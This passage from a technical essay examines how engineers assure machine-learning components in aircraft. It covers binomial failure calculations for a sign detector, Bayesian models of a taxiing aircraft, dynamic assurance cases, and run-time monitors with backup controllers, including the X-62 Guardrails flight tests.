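This is the upper end of a binomial distribution, which describes the number of times an event occurs in a fixed number of independent trials. With a miss rate of 0.1, the term for seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.68 × 10⁻⁵. Eight misses add 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, and the remaining cases add less than 2 × 10⁻⁷. The total is about 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed sign in 20,000 approaches, which is a quarter of the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴. The failure probability grows quickly with the miss rate and reaches the target when the miss rate is just under 0.124.

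On these assumptions, a network that misses the sign in one image out of ten can form part of a component that misses one sign in 20,000. The number of detections needed for an alert has a large effect, as these results from the same formula show:

| Detections needed | Misses that prevent an alert | Failure probability at a miss rate of 0.1 | Highest miss rate that meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
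| 5 | 8 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ | about 0.172 |
| 6 | 7 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | about 0.124 |
| 7 | 6 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | about 0.083 |

Pai chose six detections and turned the results into requirements. Every image in the analysis contains a sign, so the network can err only by missing it, and the miss rate is also the generalisation error on such images. Pai requires a true generalisation error of at most 0.124 and a measured miss rate of at most 0.1 on the test images. The gap allows for the chance that the measured miss rate is lower than the true error, and Pai uses it to calculate a minimum test size of about 26,000 independent images.

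The formula also assumes that the network is equally likely to miss the sign in each image, although a sign 85 metres away looks smaller than one at 66 metres. In a 2024 mailing-list thread, *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, one of Ladkin's critics, Jones, argued that trials with unequal probabilities require the Poisson binomial distribution instead. Ladkin replied that nothing harder to handle than the binomial was needed. The binomial formula is at least cautious in this example, because if the images are independent and the average miss rate is 0.1, unequal rates make seven or more misses less likely than it predicts. For instance, if the network never misses the sign in the six nearest images and misses it in each of the six farthest with probability 0.2, the average miss rate is still 0.1, but seven misses are impossible.

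### A different answer from the same example

Pai adapted the example from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by engineers at the Technical University of Munich. That study required only five detections and allowed the network to miss the sign in up to 19% of images. According to Pai, it based this limit on a Poisson distribution with little justification and acknowledged that a binomial distribution would be more precise.

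A Poisson distribution describes the number of events that occur independently at a steady average rate, such as the calls a switchboard receives in an hour. It sets no upper limit on that number, so it gives some probability to 13 misses in 12 images, which is impossible. It approximates the binomial well when there are many trials and each has a small probability, but 12 trials with a probability of 0.19 do not meet those conditions.

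The difference between the two limits, 0.19 and 0.124, comes mostly from the number of detections required. If five are required, the binomial formula allows a miss rate of about 0.172, and a miss rate of 0.19 gives a failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice Pai's target. Two teams of specialists reached these different limits from the same system and the same 12 images. The consequences are small for a minor failure condition, but similar choices would matter more for a severe one.

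### A learned component in a fault tree

Pai lists his unconventional use of a fault tree as a possible threat to his method's validity, because recommended practice allows only hardware failures as basic events (the boxes at the bottom of the tree).

Pai replies that fault tree calculations need only probabilities, and that his definition supplies one for the component. The confirmation rule resembles a voting gate, which fault trees already include and which gives an output when at least a set number of its inputs occur. Here the inputs are the network's 12 responses. Pai adds that he uses the tree to specify requirements, not to show that a finished component meets them. Changing the target would change the required miss rate but not the method.

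The reply is mathematically sound, at least where an OR gate joins the learned component to other causes. If an AND gate combined the network's misses with the pilots', engineers would also have to consider whether heavy rain might hide a sign from both.

The definition does not depend on training, so it also gives a failure probability to any deterministic program, including the braking controller, whose logic errors Pai's tree leaves out. The network and the controller differ in practice because the network's developers expect it to miss some signs and can measure how many, but the controller's developers have no comparable count.

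An earlier National Academies committee on digital systems in nuclear power plants noted that software engineers disagreed about whether anyone can accurately assess software's failure probability, or whether software fails randomly at all. The committee still agreed that analysts could use such a probability to judge how much digital failures contribute to a plant's overall risk, and it preferred including software failures in the analysis to ignoring them. That supports Pai's box in the tree, although a figure good enough for comparing risks may not be good enough to show that a component meets a target.

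### What the method leaves out

Pai's calculation covers only approaches where a sign is present, so it leaves out false alarms. A network that reported a sign whenever anything looked remotely like one could meet the limit on misses and still be useless to the crew. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic without limits on false alarms and plans to extend the model to include them.

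False alerts could be frequent because an aircraft spends most of its taxiing time away from No Entry signs. Suppose the network reports a sign that isn't there in one image out of ten, and that these errors are independent. The binomial formula then gives a probability of 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ for six or more false detections in a set of 12 images. A ten-minute taxi contains about 500 such sets, so the crew would receive a false alert on roughly one taxi in four. Requiring seven detections would make false alerts about ten times rarer but lower the highest permitted miss rate from 0.124 to 0.083, so engineers have to set the two limits together.

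The method also leaves out robustness, the ability to give acceptable outputs when something disturbs the input. Pai assumes that the camera works and stays firmly mounted, that no data are lost or corrupted, that preprocessing does not distort the images, and that nothing else in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign. Machine-learning researchers usually measure robustness separately from generalisation. Pai would include abnormal inputs in the operational design domain and divide the generalisation error into a share for disturbed inputs and a share for ordinary ones, but he leaves the details to later work. The approach suits disturbances with a known frequency, such as raindrops on the lens, better than deliberate interference, because an attacker who alters a sign to fool the network does not choose images at random.

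Pai's formula helps engineers specify a component but cannot show that a finished one is good enough. Images taken a tenth of a second apart are not independent, so a network can meet the limit of 0.1 per image while the component misses far more than one sign in 5,000. Pai accepts this but argues that assuming independence does no harm while engineers are only writing requirements. His argument holds only if they also verify the component on realistic image sequences and check the limit for the whole approach as well as the limit for each image.

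An average can easily become a misleading pass mark, as in one of Pai's own requirements. It limits the share of misses in a set of 12 images to 0.187, which he calculates by adding one standard deviation to the expected number of misses and dividing by 12. That is 2.2 misses, so three would break the limit. Even with independent images, a network with a miss rate of exactly 0.1 would break it on about 11% of approaches, although the component does not fail until it misses seven images.

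The formula counts detections regardless of their order or the aircraft's position. Six detections in the first six images give the crew about half a second more time than six in the last six. At 30 knots, the aircraft travels about nine metres in that time. To calculate whether it stops before the prohibited area, engineers need a model of how the aircraft, its brakes and its crew behave over time.

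## The view that the whole system is a stochastic process

Five years before publishing the missed-sign formula, Pai worked with Erfan Asaadi and Ewen Denney on a method that follows the aircraft's position over time. They model the camera images, network, controller and aircraft movement together as one stochastic process, and use it to calculate the probability that the aircraft is on course now and will still be on course two seconds later. A system can act on this result while moving, for example by stopping when the probability falls too low.

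The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for the work through its Assured Autonomy programme, which sought evidence of safety both at design time and during operation. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes early tests by SGT, the company that then employed the three researchers, with Boeing, Collins Aerospace and the University of California, Berkeley. The teams tried their combined tools in a flight simulator and on a small aircraft. On the aircraft, the tools detected an obstacle and steered around it, and stopped the aircraft when the camera images became noisy or obscured. The programme's manager said important work remained before anyone could deploy the technology.

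### Assurance properties and assurance measures

An assurance property is a statement that must hold for a component or system to be dependable. Asaadi and colleagues chose the statement that the aircraft's nose wheel is less than 2 metres from the runway centreline. Their industrial partners had asked professional pilots what good taxiing requires. The researchers class this as a reliability property. The corresponding safety property is that the aircraft does not leave the side of the runway, so its limit is half the runway's width. An aircraft 3 metres from the centreline therefore violates the reliability property while still meeting the safety property.

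An assurance measure is a probability that expresses how confident one may be that the property holds. Let *A*ₜ be the aircraft's true offset from the centreline at time *t*, negative to the left and positive to the right. The offsets *A*₁, *A*₂, *A*₃ and so on form a stochastic process, and the assurance measure is

P(|*A*ₜ| < 2 metres), given everything observed so far.

This probability reflects both uncertainty about the aircraft's exact offset, which the system can only estimate, and randomness in future images and disturbances.

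Some assurance properties already contain a probability, such as "the chance of straying 2 metres or more is below 5%". For these, Asaadi and colleagues say that the assurance measure is either 0 or 1. A fully specified model gives a single value for the chance of straying, so the statement is either true, with a measure of 1, or false, with a measure of 0. A value of 3%, for example, gives a measure of 1. This reasoning depends on treating the model's parameters as known. Engineers who are unsure of them can still be, say, 95% confident that the chance is below 5%.

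### Steering by estimates

The network's errors affect its own later inputs, because each estimate changes the steering, and the steering changes what the camera sees next. *SAVER* (2024), a paper on checking neural networks by random sampling, gives the steering rule for a similar system on a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second:

steering angle = −0.74 × offset − 0.44 × heading error,

with the offset in metres and the angles in degrees. An aircraft that is 5 metres off the centreline and points 10 degrees further away from it gets a correction of 8.1 degrees. If the network underestimates the offset by 2 metres, the correction shrinks by about 1.5 degrees, so the aircraft returns more slowly. In a simulation with random noise in every pixel, an aircraft starting from that position had less than a 90% chance of being within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres.

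The controller in Asaadi's system is more elaborate because it responds to the error's size, duration and rate of change. An error rate for single images cannot show how these corrections add up over a taxi run.

### The network's error on a single image

Asaadi, Denney and Pai began with the network alone in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), first presented at a conference in 2019. They wanted to know how far the network's estimate might be from the true offset on an image whose true offset had not been measured.

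Because the network is deterministic, its error on any given image is a fixed number. In a simulator, engineers can calculate the error by subtracting the true offset from the estimate. In service, nobody knows the error, so the researchers describe their uncertainty about it with a probability distribution. This distribution concerns the unknown error on an image that has already arrived, whereas Pai's later failure probability concerns which image will arrive.

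The researchers used a Gaussian process, a family of random variables with one variable for each possible image. The errors on any group of images jointly follow a normal distribution, and a covariance function sets how closely the errors on two images are related. They chose the squared exponential function, which makes the correlation between two errors

*r* = exp(−*d*² / 2*ℓ*²),

where *d* is the distance between the images and *ℓ* sets how quickly the correlation fades. Similar images therefore have similar errors.

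An invented example with one known image shows how this works. Suppose that engineers expect errors to average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and then find that the network is wrong by 0.8 metres on one image. For a new image whose error has correlation *r* with the known one,

expected error = 0.8*r*, and standard deviation = √(1 − *r*²).

If the images are very similar and *r* is 0.9, the expected error is 0.72 metres with a standard deviation of 0.44, and the probability that the error is less than 1 metre in either direction is about 74%. If the images are not very similar and *r* is 0.1, the expected error is 0.08 metres with a standard deviation of almost 1, so the engineers learn almost nothing from the known image. For the known image itself, *r* is 1 and no uncertainty remains. With many known images, matrices replace the single correlation.

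Measuring the distance between two raw images would mean comparing 216,000 numbers, so the researchers used values from a late layer of the network, by which point the network has already condensed the image. They then reduced the number of values further with a standard statistical method.

They collected their data at a single airport in a commercial flight simulator. The network had learned from images of clear weather at noon. They ran it on 5,600 images of clear and overcast weather at noon, and fitted the Gaussian process to 600 of them. They tested the fitted process on other images from the same two conditions, and on images of fog at noon and clear weather at 6 pm.

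In the familiar conditions, 68% of the true errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% fell within two. A perfect fit to a normal distribution would give about 68% and 95%, and the researchers judged their model reasonably accurate. However, 9% of errors lay beyond two standard deviations, nearly twice the expected share, and these large errors matter most for safety. The test was also fairly easy, since many test images probably had close neighbours among the 600.

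The model sometimes failed even in clear noon weather. In one sequence of about 1,200 images, the predicted uncertainty was unusually large for the first 350, and some true errors still fell outside the predicted range. The researchers suspect they had fitted the model to too few similar images. In fog and at 6 pm, the uncertainty rose noticeably, and they concluded that neither the network nor the Gaussian process could be trusted in those conditions. They suggest using such a rise as a warning that conditions have changed.

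The warning depends on values from inside the network, so if the network maps two very different scenes to similar values, the Gaussian process will treat them as neighbours and may give a low uncertainty to an image for which the network's estimate is badly wrong. Asaadi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also had no accuracy requirement, so they could describe the error's distribution but not judge whether the network was accurate enough. Even if the network estimates the aircraft's offset perfectly, the aircraft can still exceed the 2-metre limit.

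### A model of the taxiing aircraft

In a 2020 study, Asaadi and colleagues built a dynamic Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a rule, often a table, that gives its probabilities for each combination of values of the variables pointing to it. Multiplying the relevant probabilities, one for each variable, gives the probability of any complete set of values. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the diagram at each time step and adds arrows from one step to the next.

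| Variable | Possible values |
|---|---|
| True offset | Nine bands, divided at 0.28, 0.85, 1.43 and 2 metres on each side of the centreline |
| Network's estimate of the offset | Six bands, divided at the centreline and at 1 and 2 metres on each side |
| Network's estimate of the heading error | Three bands: −20 to −3, −3 to 3, and 3 to 20 degrees |
| Outlier flag | Whether the image looks unlike the training images |
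| Camera image | A list of pixel values between 0 and 1 |

Only the true offset is hidden. It depends on its own value one step earlier, because an aircraft has inertia and cannot jump sideways, and on the two estimates from that earlier step, because the controller steers by them. The last arrows in the diagram come from the current image, which is evidence of where the aircraft is, and the outlier flag, which signals that this evidence may be worthless. The system's design showed no outlier detector, but the researchers included one in the model because the 2019 study had found that unusual images caused the network to make errors.

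One table describes how the aircraft moves between steps. The previous true offset and the two estimates can combine in 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 ways, and each combination has nine probabilities, one for each band the aircraft might reach. The researchers started with all nine bands equally likely and then fitted the table to simulated taxi runs. If one combination occurred 200 times in the simulations and the aircraft stayed in its band 180 of those times, the fitted probability of staying would be 0.9. A combination that never occurred keeps its nine equal probabilities.

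No table could list every possible image. The Gaussian process from 2019 could have supplied the probabilities by adding its error distribution to the network's estimate, but it needed too much computation for images. The researchers instead trained 280 decision trees, each of which sorts an image into one of the nine bands through a series of yes-or-no tests. The trees' combined results give a probability for each band. The researchers built the models from about 37,000 simulated images that had not been used to train the neural networks under study, though they came from the same simulated conditions.

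The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities of the seven bands that lie within 2 metres of the centreline. To forecast it, the researchers run the model forward without new images. The probability of reaching band *j* at the next step is

P(*A*ₜ₊₁ = *j*) = Σ P(*A*ₜ₊₁ = *j* | *A*ₜ = *i*, latest estimates) × P(*A*ₜ = *i*),

where the sum runs over the nine bands *i* in which the aircraft might be now.

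A simplified version with two bands, inside and outside the limit, shows how the forecast changes over time. Suppose that the aircraft is inside with probability 0.95. At each step, an aircraft that is inside stays there with probability 0.98, and one that is outside returns with probability 0.1. After one step, the probability of being inside is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.936. After six steps it is about 0.89, so the chance of being outside has more than doubled, from 5% to 11%, although no new image has indicated a problem.

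The real forecast has six steps of 0.33 seconds each. The researchers based this length on how long the aircraft, at its top taxiing speed, would take to run off the side of the runway after passing the 2-metre limit. Under their decision rule, the claim of safe taxiing fails when the probability of being 2 metres or more off the centreline reaches 30%. The system combined the measure with a simple estimate of how likely the aircraft was to run off the runway, and converted the result into a command to continue, slow down or stop.

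### How many violations the model caught

Asaadi and colleagues tested the model on simulated taxi runs in weather and at times of day that they had not used to build it. For each position, they checked whether the model's decision rule correctly classified the offset as acceptable or as a violation (2 metres or more). They did the same for the neural network's own estimate, counting an estimate of 2 metres or more as a warning.

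A "positive" result here means that the aircraft is within the limit, whereas a positive medical test usually indicates a problem. Sensitivity is therefore the share of acceptable positions that the method accepts, and specificity is the share of real violations that it detects.

| Test conditions | Network: acceptable positions accepted | Network: violations caught | Model: acceptable positions accepted | Model: violations caught |
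|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Network trained on clear and overcast afternoons* | | | | |
| Clear, 7:30 am | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear, 10:15 am | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| Overcast, 7:30 am | 0.87 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
| *Network trained only in clear weather* | | | | |
| Overcast, 12:15 pm | 1 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Clear, 11:45 am | 1 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.8 |

In the overcast test at 12:15 pm, which gave the starkest result, the network's estimate caught one violation in a hundred, while the probabilistic model caught 99. The network also accepted every acceptable position, but a broken instrument that always placed the aircraft on the centreline would do the same. The researchers suspect that the network's estimates were biased in these conditions.

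The drawback of this improvement was that the model rejected one acceptable position in five. If the system applied the rule at every 0.33-second step, it would raise about 36 false alarms in a minute of good taxiing, although these would probably come in clusters. An aircraft that stopped for each cluster would be safe but would stop too often to be of much use. In clear weather at 11:45 am, the model raised few false alarms but missed a fifth of the violations.

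These results support the claim that the model catches violations that the network's estimate misses. They are weaker evidence that the model's probabilities are accurate. If a model is well calibrated, about 100 violations should occur across 1,000 occasions on which it gives a 10% chance of one. The test checks only whether each probability fell on the correct side of 30%, so a model that gave 31% where it should have given 90% would score just as well. The researchers report rates without the number of violations, so the perfect scores could be based on only a few violations.

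The test also cannot show which part of the model accounts for its success. The decision trees use the same images as the neural network and were trained on thousands of labelled examples. They might recognise violations under cloud better than the network does, even without a model of how the aircraft moves. Asaadi and colleagues would dispute that reading, since they say they are comparing a model of the system with the system itself, not with the neural network. But the system's score in this test comes entirely from the network's estimate.

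### Objections and the authors' replies

All of this evidence comes from a flight simulator. Its images include weather and worn centrelines, but the study has no results from a real camera with rain on the lens or engine vibration. The researchers call their validation "admittedly not exhaustive" and say the shortage of useful data was one of their main difficulties. They propose specifying the data more systematically to include disturbed images and images altered to deceive the network.

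The bands are coarse where accuracy matters most. On a runway 30 metres wide, the outermost band would run from 2 to 15 metres, so an aircraft that has just crossed the limit would fall in the same band as one about to leave the pavement. The model therefore measures confidence in good taxiing more directly than confidence in safety. The researchers chose the bands partly to limit computation. They also argue that a small, abstract model is easier to inspect and to verify mathematically than a neural network with two million parameters.

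The researchers and their partners set the 30% threshold by engineering judgement, using conservative assumptions about the aircraft's behaviour and weighing the danger of running off the runway against the nuisance of frequent stops. In elementary decision theory, if a needless stop has a loss of 1 and a missed violation has a loss of *m*, stopping is the better choice when the probability of a violation exceeds 1/(1 + *m*). A threshold of 0.3 therefore treats a missed violation as about 2.3 times as bad as a needless stop. That ratio would be strange if a violation meant a crash, but it is less strange for a 2-metre offset from which the aircraft can usually recover. The researchers planned to replace this judgement with a more principled method.

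They also argue that the probabilistic model is cautious in unfamiliar situations. The neural network always gives a single number, however odd the image, but the probabilistic model spreads its probability over several bands. This does not guarantee that the aircraft stops. Seven of the nine bands lie within the limit, so equal probabilities would put only 2/9, or 22%, outside it. A model with no information about the aircraft's position would therefore pass the 30% test, unless the image or the outlier flag raised the figure.

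The probabilistic model is software fitted to data, so it needs assurance too. Asaadi and colleagues accept this and apply their own method to the model, using its sensitivity and specificity as assurance measures. They leave the correctness of its code to later work. However, the two layers of assurance are not independent, because the model and the neural network share a camera and a simulator. For example, a kind of glare that the simulator cannot produce would be missing from the evidence for both.

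Aerospace engineers have estimated hidden positions from imperfect sensors for decades, usually with Kalman filters. Asaadi and colleagues point out that a Kalman filter is a special kind of dynamic Bayesian network. It assumes that sensor errors average zero, follow a normal distribution and have the same uncertainty at every reading. A neural network's errors under an overcast sky can violate all three assumptions, so they let the uncertainty vary with each image. They also distinguish their measure from a conventional run-time monitor, which usually checks the system's current state without forecasting.

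### Assurance cases that change in service

An assurance measure can change several times a second, but an assurance case is usually a document that people approve before a system enters service. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), Denney, Pai and Ibrahim Habli had proposed keeping such documents up to date. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) developed the idea for software that reconfigures itself. Engineers leave blanks in the safety argument, and the software fills them with new evidence after each reconfiguration. Auditors can examine the current argument and earlier versions. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2020), Asaadi, Denney, Pai and others extended the approach to autonomous systems with learned components.

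The group later separated changes during a mission from changes between missions. The slide presentation *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) showed displays for the taxiing aircraft with the forecast offset, the probability of a violation and a recommended action. One display covered a runway intersection with no painted centreline, and another covered three anomalies: veering off the centreline, an obscured centreline and shadows. Between missions, engineers compare the number of unwanted events with the number they expected. Suppose an event occurred 5 times in 1,000 runs. They would expect one more in the next 200 and would change nothing if they saw one or none. If they saw three, they would raise the estimated probability from 5/1,000 (0.5%) to 8/1,200 (about 0.67%). The slides describe the purpose as "insight, not numbers".

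One reason to update an assurance case is that operators gradually relax precautions when nothing bad happens, which safety researchers call practical drift. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives an invented example. A safeguard is supposed to disengage the neural network when the aircraft strays too far. It succeeds in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability is 0.75. To clear the runway sooner, the operators then let the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts. Judged by the original rule, the safeguard fails on four of the next ten taxi operations. Bayesian updating adds these results to the old ones, so the estimate falls to 30/42, or 0.71.

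Denney and Pai also raise the estimated frequency of obscured runway markings, from 10 in 200 to 14 in 210. Together, the changes raise the probability of running off the side of the runway from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, about one and a half times the approved level. If the operators also delay emergency braking, the probability reaches 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, fifteen times the approved level, even if no accident has occurred.

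The counts in this example are not quite consistent. The safeguard can succeed six times only if it was needed on all ten operations, but the calculation adds only four cases of obscured markings. Correcting either count would raise the estimated risk further. Denney and Pai note that people may reasonably doubt numerical methods for very rare events. They regard the ratio of current to approved risk as a partial answer, because it depends less on the absolute figures.

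Other researchers have used similar models to calculate risk while a vehicle is moving. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes a tool that stores how likely each threat is, and how likely each safeguard is to work, under different conditions. The tool uses these probabilities to calculate a hazard rate *λ* and the probability of a hazard within time *t*, which is 1 − e^(−*λt*). At a rate of 0.01 per minute, the probability over ten minutes is about 9.5%.

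More recent models take greater account of unfamiliar inputs. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) simulates a convoy of cars that read speed-limit signs. A statistical test compares the colours in each camera image with those in the training images, and a Bayesian network combines the result with the cars' speed and spacing. When an image looks unfamiliar, the cars can switch to a simpler form of cruise control. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) includes fog, rain and lighting in a Bayesian network for a self-parking car's obstacle detector. The network's output includes a variance, which indicates how uncertain the estimate is.

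Bayesian updating can respond too slowly when conditions change. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, studied a detector that had found 2,334 traffic cones in tests and missed 106. If it then missed ten cones in a row at a badly laid out construction site, simple Bayesian counting would lower its estimated detection rate only from 95.6% to 95.2%. Herd and Heinemann therefore use a deliberately non-Bayesian rule, under which confidence rises slowly while the detector performs well and drops at once when it misses too many cones. They consider this compatible with Denney and Pai's approach, which tracks risk across the whole system. The resulting confidence figure is useful as an alarm but is not an estimate of the probability of failure.

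A more basic objection, made in *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026), is that a Bayesian network for an entire system is particularly hard to build and maintain, and that complete statistical evidence for a claim about a whole vehicle usually cannot be obtained. *CUBICS* estimates the reliability of one component at a time, separately for each combination of conditions such as rain, wind and darkness. If the system assigns a 70% probability to rain, a failure counts as 0.7 of a failure in rain and 0.3 of one in dry weather. Weighting each estimate by how often its conditions occur gives an overall figure, much like Pai's failure probability.

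Herd and colleagues applied the method to a detector of people, cars and bicycles in road scenes, and found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single average had hidden. They left the combination of several components to future work, but whether an aircraft stays on the runway depends on that combination. The taxiing model covers one aircraft, one task and five variables. A model that also included obstacles, other traffic, braking and crew would need far larger tables and much more data to fill them.

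Connecting such models to everyday operations has also proved difficult. *ACCESS* (2024) shows part of an underwater vehicle's assurance case that checks for sensor faults while the vehicle is running. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software* (Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, 2024) proposes linking the assurance case to the software that ground operators already use. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) surveys earlier work and finds that methods for revising safety arguments during operation are generally weakly linked to design-time verification.

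In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (October 2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues still listed the combination of different kinds of evidence and the faithfulness of simplified models to real systems as open research problems. They agree with Asaadi and colleagues that assurance has to cover the whole system, but they would not make a learned model its trusted core. In their design, a monitor watches the learned controller, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the monitor detects danger.

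## The view that safety should not rest on the learned component

Some engineers conclude that neither a careful development process nor a measured failure probability justifies trusting a complex trained model with people's lives. They would still use the model, but would design the rest of the system to stay safe when the model is wrong.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that relying on a critical component requires a near-complete understanding of its behaviour, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. Even after careful development and testing, engineers may be unable to explain a network's errors, so they have little reason to expect an error rate measured on one runway to hold on another. Their later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), describes attempts to make the AI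 itself trustworthy as "intrinsically difficult" and recommends working on the "safe use of AI" instead.

Ladkin, who has long defended statistical evaluation of software, acknowledges that its use for safety-related software is still controversial. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024), Ladkin argues that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose inner workings nobody can analyse. Ladkin also criticises ISO/IEC TR 5469, a guidance document on AI and safety, for treating an AI system as an oracle, a store of knowledge that ordinary software consults. The counterexample is a modified F-15 on which NASA used a neural network to adjust the flight controls. The network was part of the controller, so its mistakes could move the aircraft directly. Ladkin concludes that any safety function for such a system must sit between the controller and the actuators, but does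 not design one.

### A monitor, a switch and a backup

Aviation has a standard design for such a safety function. ASTM International published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened it in 2021. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring every part during design. Run-time assurance means checking a system while it operates and intervening when necessary.

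Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the architecture in *ASTM F3269* and trace it to a 1998 proposal for protecting a system from a capable but untrusted controller. The architecture has five parts, shown here with a possible version for the taxiing aircraft.

| Part | Task | On the taxiing aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the normal work, without full assurance | The neural network and the steering that relies on it |
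| Input manager | Checks data before the assured parts use them | Compares GPS positions with inertial measurements |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and chooses a response | Compares the aircraft's offset with a limit |
| Switch | Passes on commands from either the complex function or the backup | Disconnects the normal steering |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system safe | Brakes to a stop |

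Everything except the complex function must have the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a steering error could be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and backup all need level A, but the network does not. This may allow uses that the first issue of ED-324 will not cover, since it stops at level C. It also lets developers improve the network after certification with few changes to the certified parts. One of the standard's examples, contributed by an FAA software specialist, is an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If both the autopilot and its automatic backup misbehave, the pilot can disengage them.

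The standard also requires the system to have, at every operating point, a monitor that can detect the misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, engineers must add it or prohibit operation at that point. Stopping is a good backup for a taxiing aircraft, but an aircraft in flight needs another one, such as climbing away from the runway.

A monitor can check the component's output or only the behaviour of the whole aircraft. Monitoring the aircraft is often simpler because designing the monitor requires no knowledge of neural networks. However, such a monitor cannot react until the network's error has begun to move the aircraft.

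### The time an intervention needs

Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 10 metres per second along a runway 30 metres wide when glare from the low sun degrades the camera image. The network estimates the aircraft's position wrongly, and the controller turns the aircraft until it points 10 degrees away from the centreline. The aircraft now moves towards the edge of the runway at 10 × sin 10°, or about 1.7 metres per second.

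A GPS-based monitor checks the offset three times a second and intervenes after two consecutive readings beyond 2 metres. In the worst case, the aircraft crosses that threshold just after a reading, so detection takes 0.67 seconds. The switch then disconnects the normal steering, and the brakes take another 0.5 seconds to act. If the aircraft keeps its heading, its sideways movement after crossing the threshold is

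*v* sin *θ* × (*t* + *v*/2*a*),

where *v* is the speed, *θ* the angle from the centreline, *t* the total delay and *a* the braking deceleration. With braking at 3 metres per second squared, this comes to 4.9 metres. The aircraft stops 6.9 metres from the centreline, with about 8 metres of runway to spare.

At 20 metres per second, the aircraft moves 15.6 metres sideways and leaves the runway, even though every part of the safety system has worked. Even moving the threshold to the centreline would not prevent this. Engineers would have to limit the speed, strengthen the braking or use a monitor that predicts the drift earlier.

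An earlier trigger also causes more unnecessary stops. A network that misjudges one image in 1,000 and processes ten images a second is wrong every 100 seconds on average. That is too often for the aircraft to stop each time, so the network still has to perform well. Nagarajan and colleagues also warn of chattering, in which control passes rapidly back and forth because the system keeps crossing the threshold.

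### Demonstrations and flight tests

Engineers at Collins Aerospace built a version of this architecture for a Boeing system that uses a camera to taxi an aircraft. Their paper, *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), describes monitors based on inertial sensors, GPS and computer vision, with a manager that can command the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. According to Cofer in the same paper, the demonstration system remained safe despite defects in the learned component.

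*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later collision-avoidance demonstration with Boeing. A neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a way to avoid another aircraft. Run-time assurance software predicted where each plan would lead and chose between them. Some runs used an intentionally defective network. Such demonstrations show that the system can respond to planted faults, but not how many naturally occurring faults it would miss.

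*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a system called Guardrails on a full-size aircraft, the X-62 VISTA, which is a modified F-16 fighter. The tests took place during five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California in September 2024. Guardrails supervised a human pilot, although its designers also intend it for AI pilots.

Instead of switching abruptly to a backup, Guardrails blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. At each moment, it simulates that turn from the aircraft's current position and finds the smallest margin, *h*, that would remain before the aircraft broke a limit or failed to complete the turn. It then calculates

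command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command,

where *λ* = e^(−*βh*) while *h* is positive, and *λ* = 1 once the margin has gone. The constant *β* sets how late the system acts. With an illustrative value of 0.01 per foot, the backup has a weight of less than 1% when the margin is 500 feet, 37% at 100 feet and 100% at zero. The pilot therefore keeps partial control near a limit.

The radius of the turn is *V*²/(*g* tan *φ*), where *V* is the speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *φ* the bank angle. At 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres and the half-turn takes 37 seconds. An aircraft flying straight at a boundary has to begin the turn at least one radius away, with extra room for rolling into the bank.

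The aircraft completed all 14 test points. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and Guardrails kept the aircraft between them. In another, the pilot tried to exceed a limit of 4 g by pulling hard on the stick. Guardrails never commanded more than the limit, but the measured load exceeded it by a fraction of a g, which Singletary and colleagues attribute to a delay in the aircraft's response.

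The mathematical model ruled out such an overshoot because it assumes that the load approaches its commanded value without passing it. The model also treats the aircraft as a point mass and ignores wind. The proof of safety applies to that model, so engineers need extra margin for the ways the real aircraft differs. The tests are good evidence that a monitor can restrain an uncooperative pilot, but not that it can tell when a neural network has misread an image, because they involved limits that conventional instruments can measure directly.

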